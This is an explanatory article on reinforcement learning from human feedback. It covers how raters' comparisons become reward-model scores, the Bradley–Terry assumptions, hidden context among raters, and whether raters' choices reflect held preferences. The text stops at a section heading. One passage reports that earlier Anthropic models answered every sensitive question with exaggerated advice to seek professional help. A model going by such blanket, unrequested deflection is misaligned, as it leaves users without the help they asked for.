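# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way of eliciting values, and the objection that it uses people as training signals without studying them

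## How reinforcement learning from human feedback collects people's judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Chatbot companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have used it since the early 2020s to turn models that only continue a text into assistants that follow instructions. Researchers often describe the aim as aligning a model with "human values". Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note this usage in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, but say their own system follows the stated preferences of a particular group of people instead. If RLHF does teach values, developers must learn at some point in the procedure what people consider important, and why.

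RLHF collects preferences, which rank one option above another and need not come with a reason. A value is what a person or community considers worth pursuing or respecting, together with the reasons and context that give it meaning. Several critics object, in different ways, that RLHF treats the people who supply preferences as a source of data and never studies the people themselves. Whether the critics are right depends first on who gives the judgements, what instructions they receive, and how much of each judgement the developer keeps.

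### From a prompt to a score

The procedure starts with a prompt, the text that a user types. Suppose a user's mother has a few weeks to live. Her doctors have told the user but not yet her, and the user asks a chatbot whether to tell her.

The developer runs the model on this prompt more than once, and the answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random. Answer A is frank and recommends telling the mother soon, in plain words, because she may have people to see and affairs to settle. Answer B is gentle. It opens with sympathy, suggests asking the mother how much she wants to know, and lets her set the pace.

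A rater then reads both outputs, A and B, and must pick one. The recorded choice is called a comparison. Raters are the people, usually paid contractors, who judge a model's output for training or testing. Research papers also call them labellers, annotators or crowdworkers.

Developers next train a second model, the reward model, on many thousands of comparisons. It takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, or score. Training adjusts it until the answers that raters picked tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. This training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater picks one answer over the other. The trained reward model can score answers that nobody has read.

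In the last step the chatbot writes answers to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting point. In the form that OpenAI used, the quantity to maximise for a prompt *x* and an answer *y* is:

reward = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [ π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) ]

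Here *r* is the reward model's score, π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to the answer, and π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it gave to the same answer before this step began. β is the weight on the penalty for drift. Ouyang and colleagues set it at 0.02, while Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), used 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty.

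The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those raters compared. If training moves a chatbot far from those answers, it can produce ones that score highly but that people dislike. Some of Anthropic's earlier models answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice to seek therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues traced this to their data. For hostile prompts, they had asked workers to pick the *more* harmful of two answers, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but gave little idea of what a thoughtful answer would look like. Such a model would probably have told the user in the example to see a counsellor, whatever raters thought about telling the mother.

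Raters take no part in this last step. OpenAI's used 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, and only the reward model scored them. Anthropic's used about 506,000 prompts, nearly three quarters of them written by a language model.

### Two early systems

The two papers appeared within weeks of each other. OpenAI's paper described InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions. Anthropic's paper described an assistant meant to be helpful and harmless. Both teams relied on a few dozen people for most of their judgements, but recruited and used them quite differently.

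| | InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | Helpful and harmless assistant (Bai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI | About 30 regular workers from Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, plus a larger group for occasional tasks |
| Who wrote the prompts | Mostly OpenAI's customers | The raters |
| Answers on screen | 4 to 9, for the rater to rank | 2, with several degrees of preference |
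| Amount of data | About 33,000 training prompts, each giving up to 36 pairs | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness |
| Reported agreement | 72.6% between raters | About 63% between raters and researchers |

OpenAI screened candidate labellers with four tests. In the first two, candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. In the third, candidates wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7. In the fourth, the only test of what candidates might know that the researchers did not, they said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two tests and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third, though the final choice was subjective. The first three tests therefore measured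 how close candidates came to the researchers' own judgement.

According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), developers typically use this kind of filter. They measure how often raters agree with one another and with experts, and keep only those who match the experts closely. OpenAI's figures are some evidence against the worry that such screening creates the consensus a developer later reports. The company also hired a separate group who took no screening test and supplied no training data, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened raters did.

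Anthropic chose not to filter workers by agreement. Its researchers invited US-based workers with a "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and then looked at the most prolific, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data so far. They kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, conjecturing that people who write well and raise interesting subjects also judge answers better. They vetted the Upwork workers in a similarly light way.

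The instructions differed too. OpenAI gave its raters detailed written guidance, an onboarding process and a chat room for questions. Raters were to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpfulness took priority while the team was collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness took priority in the final evaluations. Even then, a much more helpful answer could still be rated higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in a "high stakes domain" such as therapy or medical advice. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

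The wording of the instructions can determine which answer a rater chooses in a case like the dying mother's. A rater who finds answer B more useful but a little evasive could correctly choose B under the training instructions and A under the evaluation instructions, without changing their mind.

Anthropic left more to its workers' judgement. "We simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit," Bai and colleagues write of helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic did tell the workers to reward honesty and that lying is not helpful. If a person told the AI about a "difficult personal situation", help might mean empathy and understanding, but if the person wanted something practical, a concise reply was better. On sensitive questions, the AI was supposed to be humbler than usual and encourage people to seek expert advice. The user with the dying mother brings both a painful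 situation and a practical question, so the worker has to decide how to balance the two.

Who wrote the prompt also matters. OpenAI's raters mostly read requests from strangers and tried to infer what the stranger wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the inference could be wrong, and that raters could not see where an answer would be used. Anthropic's workers wrote their own prompts, picked one of two replies and continued the conversation from it. That puts the rater closer to the position of a real user, but the resulting comparison doesn't show whether the worker's situation was real. A worker who asked about a dying mother might have had one, or might have invented her for the task.

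The two headline agreement figures measure different things. OpenAI measured how often its raters agreed with one another, while Anthropic measured how often its workers agreed with its own researchers, on about 320 examples. Anthropic's researchers called their result poor. OpenAI called its own rate quite high, noting that researchers on an earlier project about summarising texts had agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Random choices between two options would agree half the time. At OpenAI, a second rater would have disagreed with the first in roughly one case out of four. To save money, OpenAI had a single rater judge most of the comparisons, so nobody knows which of those judgements a second rater would have disputed.

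Careful raters can still disagree. Anthropic's team tried having workers review each other's conversations and found that people who often raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores, because the choice between two answers was harder. A project that kept only its high-agreement raters would therefore tend to lose people who raise difficult topics, such as a dying parent.

### What a comparison records

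Suppose a rater compares two answers to a prompt, A and B, and picks B. The reward model trains on the prompt, the two answers and the fact that she picked B. The record is the same whether she chose B because she regrets once telling her own father the truth too bluntly, because the instructions mention empathy, or because A contained a clumsy sentence.

Developers collect more than the reward model uses. OpenAI's raters gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 7 and filled in a set of yes-or-no labels, such as whether the answer gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. These labels describe the answer, not why the rater preferred it. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that covers practice up to 2026, that Anthropic's interface gave workers room for notes on the conversation. Those notes could have included reasons, but the training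 described in Anthropic's paper used only the prompts, the answers and the choices.

Before training, developers usually discard information about how strongly raters preferred an answer. Anthropic's workers could show the strength of their preference, and the instructions told them to press a button near the middle when two answers seemed equally good or bad. The team then left out every comparison with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight. This excludes the judgement of a worker who could not decide about the dying mother, and it gives one who leaned towards B the same weight as one who found A cruel. OpenAI encouraged its raters to mark ties, then dropped the ties before training. Lambert describes it as normal practice for raters to fill in a graded scale and for the developer to turn their ratings into a plain choice between two answers.

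Raters can sometimes decline to choose, but the reward model doesn't reflect this either. OpenAI's screen had a "Skip" button, and the researchers asked raters to skip tasks that were very unclear or required expertise they lacked. In Anthropic's interface, the conversation went on from whichever answer the worker chose, so a worker who disliked both still had to pick one to continue. A rater might hold the considered view about values that no chatbot should advise anyone on this question without knowing the mother, but they couldn't express that view by comparing A and B.

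In two partial exceptions, people could express something that neither of the model's answers contained. Before collecting any comparisons for the reward model, OpenAI had raters write good answers to about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Late in Anthropic's project, workers from Upwork could rewrite a reply, and the dataset recorded the new version as better than the old one. Anthropic's researchers estimate that this affected less than 10% of the data from that phase. The rater with regrets about her father could have written the advice she wished she had received, though the data would still not show where it came from.

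The rater's background is missing for a different reason. OpenAI evidently knew which rater had made each comparison, since it divided its raters into five groups and tested how well reward models trained on four groups predicted the fifth group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data. The small drop suggests that the reward model had learned something this set of raters shared, but it is little evidence about people unlike them. The reward model takes in only a prompt and an answer, so it cannot score the same answer differently for different kinds of people. Both companies also sent their raters demographic surveys, but these were anonymous, which protected the workers and prevented anyone from matching their survey answers to their choices.

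Both teams were in regular contact with their raters. Anthropic's researchers exchanged messages with their regular workers every day and discussed difficult cases. They report hearing about software faults, slow models and pay, and they raised rates when a slower model made the tasks take longer. OpenAI asked its raters whether the instructions were clear, whether the work was enjoyable or repetitive, and whether the pay was fair. All 19 who replied found the instructions clear. These were sensible questions for an employer, but none concerned what the raters cared about in the models' answers, or why.

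### Where people's judgements enter training in 2026

Raters still compare answers for the leading laboratories. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a technical report on two configurations of the same model, Anthropic writes that workers from outside platforms help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The passage mentions fair pay and safe working practices but omits the number of workers, the screening criteria and the rates of agreement, all of which the company reported in its 2022 paper.

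This work has become more industrial, and Lambert describes developers buying comparisons from specialised vendors. The buyer and vendor first agree on long instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases, and the vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches. A smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost around $500,000, and the buyer may throw out much of the early data while both sides work out what they want. Researchers who buy through a vendor have less direct contact with raters than Anthropic's researchers, who shared a chat channel with theirs. Lambert considers data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and says that as of 2026 no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to gather it.

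Ordinary users also supply judgements. Chatbot interfaces sometimes show two replies and let the user pick the better one, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Some developers train on these signals, and others use them only to compare models. A user rating a reply about a dying mother may really have one, which cannot be assumed of a hired rater. But a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records even less than a comparison, because it does not show what the user would have preferred instead.

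Developers can now also use AI feedback, in which a language model takes the rater's place. The developer gives the model a prompt, two answers and often a written principle, and records which answer it picks. These choices have the same form as a rater's comparisons, and a reward model can train on either. According to Lambert, many new projects skip human data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model because collecting judgements from people is slow and expensive.

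The written principles may come from a document such as Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. According to the Anthropic system card, the later stages of training aim to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in that document, but the card does not explain how the training applies it. Human judgement enters here through the people who write the document. They can give reasons and state exceptions, which a rater choosing between A and B cannot. But they are far fewer than the model's users, and a person or a model must still decide what a principle about honesty and kindness means in the case of the dying mother.

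OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that trains the model to reason before it answers, which OpenAI says also helps it follow the company's guidelines and policies. The card's account of training does not mention raters. For the preceding model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI had listed information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". People still contribute to the training data, however. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (subject to users' settings), synthetic data from OpenAI's own models, and material that the company and its vendors created, some of it with "experienced professionals".

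OpenAI does not specify whether those professionals wrote answers, compared them or drew up rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer, and once an expert has written one, a person or a model can apply it many times. Rubrics are easier to find in testing than in training. Both Anthropic and OpenAI report results on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians. For the prognosis question, a palliative care doctor might require that an answer tell the user to find out what the mother wants to know. This criterion records a professional judgement that readers could only guess at from a choice of B over A. But it is the doctor's judgement, and the mother or the daughter might judge differently.

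For some tasks, no one needs to judge the individual answer. Lambert's examples are mathematics, where a program can mark the correct answer as the better one, and a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g. People still choose the problems and decide what counts as correct. These methods work where a developer can state the standard in advance, but nobody has a program that checks whether a daughter should tell her mother she is dying. Training on such questions has to draw on raters, users, experts, or a model working from principles that a company wrote. Lambert says the balance of human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

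## What the reward model assumes about a choice

Most developers turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which was introduced in 1952 to rank things that people had compared in pairs. The model relies on a simple theory of how people choose, and a reward model's scores represent raters' preferences only to the extent that this theory is right.

### The formula and the training loss

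For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the formula is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

P(A over B) is the probability that a rater picks A, r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Solving for the gap gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

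Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))

Here *n* is the number of comparisons and *i* counts through them. For each one, *xᵢ* is the prompt, *yᵢ⁺* is the answer the rater picked and *yᵢ⁻* is the one the rater rejected. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the same curve as in the first formula, and Σ adds up the results. If B currently scores 2 points more than A, a rater who picks B adds 0.13 to the sum and a rater who picks A adds 2.13, so the second rater's choice changes the scores more.

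Only the gaps between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*). A high score therefore means that raters would tend to pick an answer over its rivals, though they might all think it poor. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. Liu and colleagues show that this method is derived using the same formula, so the assumptions below apply to it too.

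### Four assumptions

The first assumption is that each answer has a single score, whichever answer it is compared with. The results for two pairs can therefore determine what the result for a third should be. Let C be a third reply to the user with the dying mother, one that only recommends a counsellor. If 60% of raters pick A over B, and 60% pick B over C, the scores in each pair differ by about 0.41. A's score is then about 0.81 higher than C's, so 69% of raters should pick A over C. If only half of them do, no set of three scores fits all the results.

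*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) turns this into a general test in which the log odds around any loop of answers must add up to zero. Raters who pay equally little attention to every pair still pass, because their inattention shrinks all the gaps between answers by the same proportion. If attention varies from pair to pair, the choices generally fail. Passing is weak evidence of careful judgement, because raters who fall back on a habit, such as favouring concise answers or a familiar format, can also produce choices that fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

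Training produces scores even when people's choices don't fit the reward model's formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training finds the closest match the formula allows, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The scores then depend partly on which pairs the developer chose to show people.

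The reward model also assumes that all raters share one set of scores, so it gives a hospice nurse and someone who has never seen anyone die the same chance of picking A.

Those scores must also be stable over time, but the formula allows a rater to choose differently on different days, especially when two answers have similar scores. In the experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One reply in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

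A Bradley–Terry model can account for such results. Raters who pick their favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would make the same choice both times in 68% of cases. But ten people who had changed their minds over the three days could produce the same figure, and then a single fixed score would not describe either their old view or their new one.

Finally, the formula treats any disagreement between raters as random error. It predicts more disagreement when the two responses have closer reward scores.

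### One split, several populations

Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B to the question about the dying mother, and 60 choose A. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 in A's favour. That would be a sensible summary if every rater were torn but leaned slightly towards frankness. But the gap is the same if 60 firmly believe that the mother has a right to know soon and 40 firmly believe that she should set the pace.

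*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no analysis of such data can tell these cases apart if each choice is anonymous and raters must pick a side. The paper adds the possibility that some raters have no preference between the answers and pick at random, and it limits how many there could be. With a 60/40 split, at most 80 of the 100 could be choosing at random, because 20 firm supporters of A plus half of the other 80 also makes 60.

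| Who the raters might be | Fitted gap | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers | Would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who each pick A 60% of the time | 0.41 | About 48% | 48% | None |
| 60 firmly for A, 40 firmly for B | 0.41 | About 48% | 0% | None |
| 20 firmly for A, 80 with no preference | 0.41 | About 48% | 40% | 80 |

The two right-hand columns of the table show what would separate the cases. Asking the same rater twice measures how much of the disagreement lasts, and letting raters decline shows how many had no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both. Their proof assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first, and they tested it only on simulated data. Even so, the practical point is simple. A developer might average out the wavering of the first group, offer different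 answers to the two camps in the second, and ask the third group a better question, but an ordinary set of comparisons gives no grounds for choosing among these. OpenAI, which had one rater judge most comparisons and dropped the ties, could not have made the distinction from its training data. (Whether people who waver hold any opinion at all is a separate problem, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise.)

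The fitted gap also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. The 60 who choose A might care only a little, so that each would be 1 unit better off with A. The 40 who choose B might care a great deal, perhaps because they saw a parent take bad news badly, so that each would be 5 units better off with B. The group as a whole would then be 140 units better off with B. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, the split is still 60 to 40 and A still gets the higher score.

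Strength of feeling can also affect the split, because people who care little may waver more. If each rater followed a personal Bradley–Terry formula, with a gap of 1 for those who prefer A and 5 for those who prefer B, only about 44 of the 100 would pick A, and B would win. But the curve flattens at its ends, so a rater with a gap of 50 would pick B hardly more often than one with a gap of 5, who already does so more than 99% of the time.

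*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes standard RLHF as serving a "mythical user" whose single set of scores best explains everyone's choices. It compares the average benefit to real users with the best achievable average. Let benefits run from 0 to 1, and let *s* be the number that multiplies a difference in benefit before it enters the formula for choice probabilities, so that a larger *s* means users more consistently choose the option that benefits them more. With one comparison from each user, every method can fall short of the best average by a factor of about *s*/2 when *s* is large. For RLHF the factor is at least about *s*, and it can grow exponentially if the method must also keep the chatbot near its starting point.

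The researchers constructed these worst cases to find the limits, and they do not estimate the loss in any existing chatbot. A rival method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for answers that hold up against any alternative in head-to-head choices, and it achieves the *s*/2 limit. Some of the loss therefore comes from the way RLHF uses comparisons, and the rest from comparisons themselves.

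### Pooling raters who differ for unrecorded reasons

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. Their main theorem is that, when comparisons are unlimited and every pair is equally likely to come up, a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of the time raters choose it over another answer, averaged over all the answers it could be compared with.

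Adding a third answer can reverse the order in which the reward model ranks the first two. Suppose 60 raters put the frank answer A first, the gentle answer B second and the counsellor answer C last. The other 40 put B first, C second and A last. A wins 60% of the time against each opponent, so its average is 60%. B wins 40% of the time against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70%. B therefore gets the highest score, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B. When A and B were the only answers in the data, A scored 0.41 higher than B.

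Rules of this kind also reward people for misreporting. If the 60 who want A falsely put C above B, B's average drops to 40% and A wins.

To show the harm, Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps US high school students apply to college. The company trains it on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the few who depend on the money. The theorem shows only that a developer who wanted to maximise the average benefit would not get it from these scores. Who ought to count, and how much, is a separate question of representation.

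Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any algorithm that tries to recover average benefit from the same comparisons will get it wrong for some population, even with unlimited data. The scores do rank answers by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. This might be true of raters who are merely tired, but it is unlikely to be true of raters who disagree about whether to tell a dying woman the truth. The average is also not always a better target than the Borda count, which plays down extreme feelings. The same researchers warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

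Several repairs add information about the rater to the formula. The simplest, which Liu and colleagues describe, multiplies the gap by a reliability term that differs from one rater to the next, so careful raters count for more than careless ones. But all raters still share one set of scores, so the term measures how closely a person follows the common ranking. A thoughtful rater who always prefers the gentle answer would be classed as unreliable if most people prefer the frank one. Later versions let reliability vary with the type of prompt or the rater's background, which helps with uneven expertise but doesn't solve this problem.

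Personalised reward models go further by taking in information about the rater, so they can give the same answer different scores for different people. The two camps of 60 and 40 could then each have their own scores. The developer must collect that information and must still decide which scores to train the chatbot on, which more data would not settle. Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be an average, a subgroup's scores, an individual's, or some compromise that is robust to disagreement.

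A different fix, in *ResponseRank* (2025), ranks whole comparisons by how strong the preference was and fits scores to that ranking. It can use the difference between a rater who leans towards B and one who finds A cruel, but it still assumes a single score per answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that needs no information about raters. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, and a wide range is a sign that something unrecorded is affecting the choices. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, where workers had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. When the two sets were combined without labels, the figure fell to 53%, so the method had detected the conflict between the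 two instructions from the comparisons alone.

It could not have named them. The researchers recommend that developers read the answers with wide ranges and work out why the ranges are wide. The width itself is also not fully reliable. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no estimator from a broad standard class can reliably recover how much raters' preferences vary without information about who made each choice. Without it, the estimated range depends partly on the shape that the method assumes.

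### Changing people's choices to fit the formula

All these repairs change the formula to suit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead kept the formula and looked for ways to bring people's choices into line with it.

Participants in the experiments learned a simple computer game in which a vehicle delivers a package across a grid. Each move subtracts a point, each coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, which they could reasonably do in at least two ways. They could add up the points along each path, as most RLHF research assumes people do, or they could judge how good the decisions were, which favors a path that heads for the goal over one that detours for a coin. The two approaches mostly give the same result for a single chatbot reply, so the experiments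 are more relevant to long tasks with many steps.

The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one approach or the other. They displayed the relevant figure beside each path, taught people to calculate it, or changed the question from the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers had taught everyone the true points, so they could measure how well each formula predicted people's choices and compare that with how well it predicted a control group's.

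| Change | People per group | Closer to adding up points? | Closer to judging decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure displayed beside each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
| New question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The display is only a demonstration, since a developer who knew the true points would not need raters. Training worked well until people had to apply it to a new game, where those who had learned the harder calculation seemed to tire. People without the training were already judging decisions rather than adding up points, which left less room for change. Rewording the question had small and unpredictable effects. In another version of the game that involved luck, one wording moved people significantly towards a formula the researchers had not intended.

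Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the interventions improve measurement rather than fit people to the algorithm. They say the interventions change only how a person expresses a preference, not what the person wants. The question "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous, and a rater who knows which meaning is intended gives data that are easier to interpret. As evidence beyond the raters' conformity, they report that in most conditions a reward model trained on the altered choices led more often to near-optimal play, as judged by the true points.

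In one condition, however, closer agreement with the assumed model of choice did not give a more accurate picture of what was worth doing. The researchers trained people to add up points, and they did so reliably, but the reward models trained on their choices performed worse than the control group's. The researchers attributed this to a technical weakness of the formula based on adding up points.

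The case for measurement also depends on the game's points being fixed in advance, which let the researchers check that an intervention had brought them closer to the truth. Value questions, such as the one about the dying mother, have no fixed points to check against. If a developer asks raters which answer has better immediate outcomes, many might choose B, which spares her distress today. If the developer asks which reflects better decision-making, they might choose A. Either question could yield consistent data that fit the formula well, and the developer would have settled much of the matter by choosing which to ask. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention that a developer may want people to follow a particular model because it makes the algorithm more efficient or easier to run. For a question about values, that would mean fitting people to the algorithm for a reason unrelated to what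 they care about.

A more promising idea in the same paper is to collect choices under different questions and keep each set separate. In its lottery example, winning is a better outcome than losing, but buying a ticket is a bad decision. A developer who asks only about outcomes or only about decisions will miss the other judgment.

### What raters believe about the system they are training

A choice can also depend on what the rater thinks the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The cliff road is better only if the car drives very well, so two people who care equally about speed and safety will choose differently if they disagree about how well it drives.

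To test this, the researchers recruited 259 people and told them their choices would help improve a self-driving car. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of simulated drives. All the drives were legal, and in each pair one was faster and the other more cautious.

People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis also left out a lot of data. Attention checks and balancing reduced each group to 46 people, and the researchers used only the answers that participants had marked as extremely confident. They defend this as a way to remove careless responses, but it limits the result to the most confident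 judgements of the most attentive people. The result is reasonable evidence that beliefs about a system can shift preferences, but weaker evidence of how much they do so in ordinary rating work.

Simulations in the same paper suggest that the beliefs matter for training. The researchers generated artificial choices from a rater who assumed a certain level of clumsiness, and used them to train agents whose real clumsiness varied. Results were generally best when the assumed level was close to the real one. When an agent acted at random half the time, choices from a rater who expected perfect control led it to walk too near the cliffs. But for a slightly clumsy agent, assuming perfect control worked better than assuming the true level.

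Dandekar and colleagues recommend that developers show raters how the current system behaves before asking for judgements. They acknowledge that a developer could steer the choices by hiding failures, so they propose showing a representative sample. This intervenes less than teaching people a formula, because it corrects a factual belief and leaves raters free to weigh the facts as they like.

Something similar to the driving study's result could plausibly happen when people rate chatbots, although the study's participants didn't rate any. One rater might choose the gentle answer B because she thinks the mother should set the pace. Another might believe in telling the mother soon, but choose B because she doubts that a chatbot can handle the daughter's next message tactfully. Their comparisons would be identical. In the driving study, the researchers could tell that the videos had changed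 people's beliefs about the car because they had also asked participants to write down which skills the car still needed to learn.

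## Whether raters' answers express preferences they hold

A rater who picks answer B for the user with the dying mother may believe that the mother should set the pace at which she is told. Another rater may have no view on how to tell a person she is dying, and pick B only because the screen requires a choice. The training data records both choices as a preference for B.

They differ in measurement validity, the degree to which a recorded answer reflects what the researcher set out to measure. Validity is different from reliability, which is how well a measurement repeats. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid.

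Research on disagreement between raters, such as Siththaranjan and colleagues' work on hidden context, is mostly about how to combine people's preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should first check whether the recorded answers are preferences at all. They draw on sixty years of psychology and survey research, which has found that people regularly answer questions they have no opinion about.

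### Four explanations for one choice

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four categories, and the question about the dying mother could produce any of them.

| Category | Why a rater might pick B | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no opinion | She has never thought about the question and wants to finish the task | She picks A about half the time when she sees the same pair again |
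| Constructed preference: the rater forms an opinion while answering | B's opening words of sympathy caught her attention | New wording or a new order changes her choice |
| Fault of the instrument: the task distorts the answer | She misread the instructions or only skimmed A | She also gives high marks to answers that plainly failed |
| Held preference | She has long thought that patients should decide how much they hear | Her choice survives repetition and rewording, and fits her other answers |

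The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea of a non-attitude. In 1964 he reported that when people were asked the same political questions again, their later answers on several issues bore little relation to their earlier ones. He concluded that many of them had no stable opinion and had answered anyway. Later survey researchers suggested that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that adding a "don't know" option greatly changes the results.

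A rater comparing A and B has an easier task than Converse's respondents, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept, because both texts are on the screen. But she could prefer B because it reads more smoothly, without having any opinion on whether to tell the mother. Her preference about prose would be real, but a reward model could learn from it to favour gentleness about death. Even a person with a firm opinion might give unstable answers, because she could understand a vague question differently on different days.

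Constructed preferences are a separate problem. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of options and build a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. In 1971, he and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown that people may choose one gamble over another yet put a higher price on the one they turned down.

Something similar happens when people judge chatbots. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared raters' scores for answers shown one at a time with their scores for answers shown side by side, both on a scale from 1 to 7. The two methods ordered the answers inconsistently in 58% of 500 comparisons. Ties may account for some of this, but the researchers think that raters attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. For example, an answer that looks clear and useful on its own might look harsh next to another.

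Wording can have the same effect. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described framing effects, where two descriptions of the same facts lead to different choices. The standard example is a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". The user in the prognosis question could write that the doctors give her mother "a few weeks to live" or that they expect her "to die within weeks". If a rater picks B after reading one version and A after reading the other, the developer has learned about the effect of the wording as well as about the rater.

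Few raters will already have an opinion about a stranger's dying mother, but someone who thinks the case through for the first time may reach a view she would defend later. Forming a judgement on the spot is therefore not a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when the result depends on things that should not matter, such as the choice between synonyms or the order of the answers.

People can also lose track of what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected. Participants did not notice in 91% of the 200 swapped trials. One picked an answer explaining that the "morning star" is the planet Venus, then praised the swapped answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". This is good evidence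 that raters will defend a choice they never made, but weaker evidence that their first choice was arbitrary, because the swap came afterwards and some justifications still fitted the answer they had really chosen.

### Consistent answers to a different question

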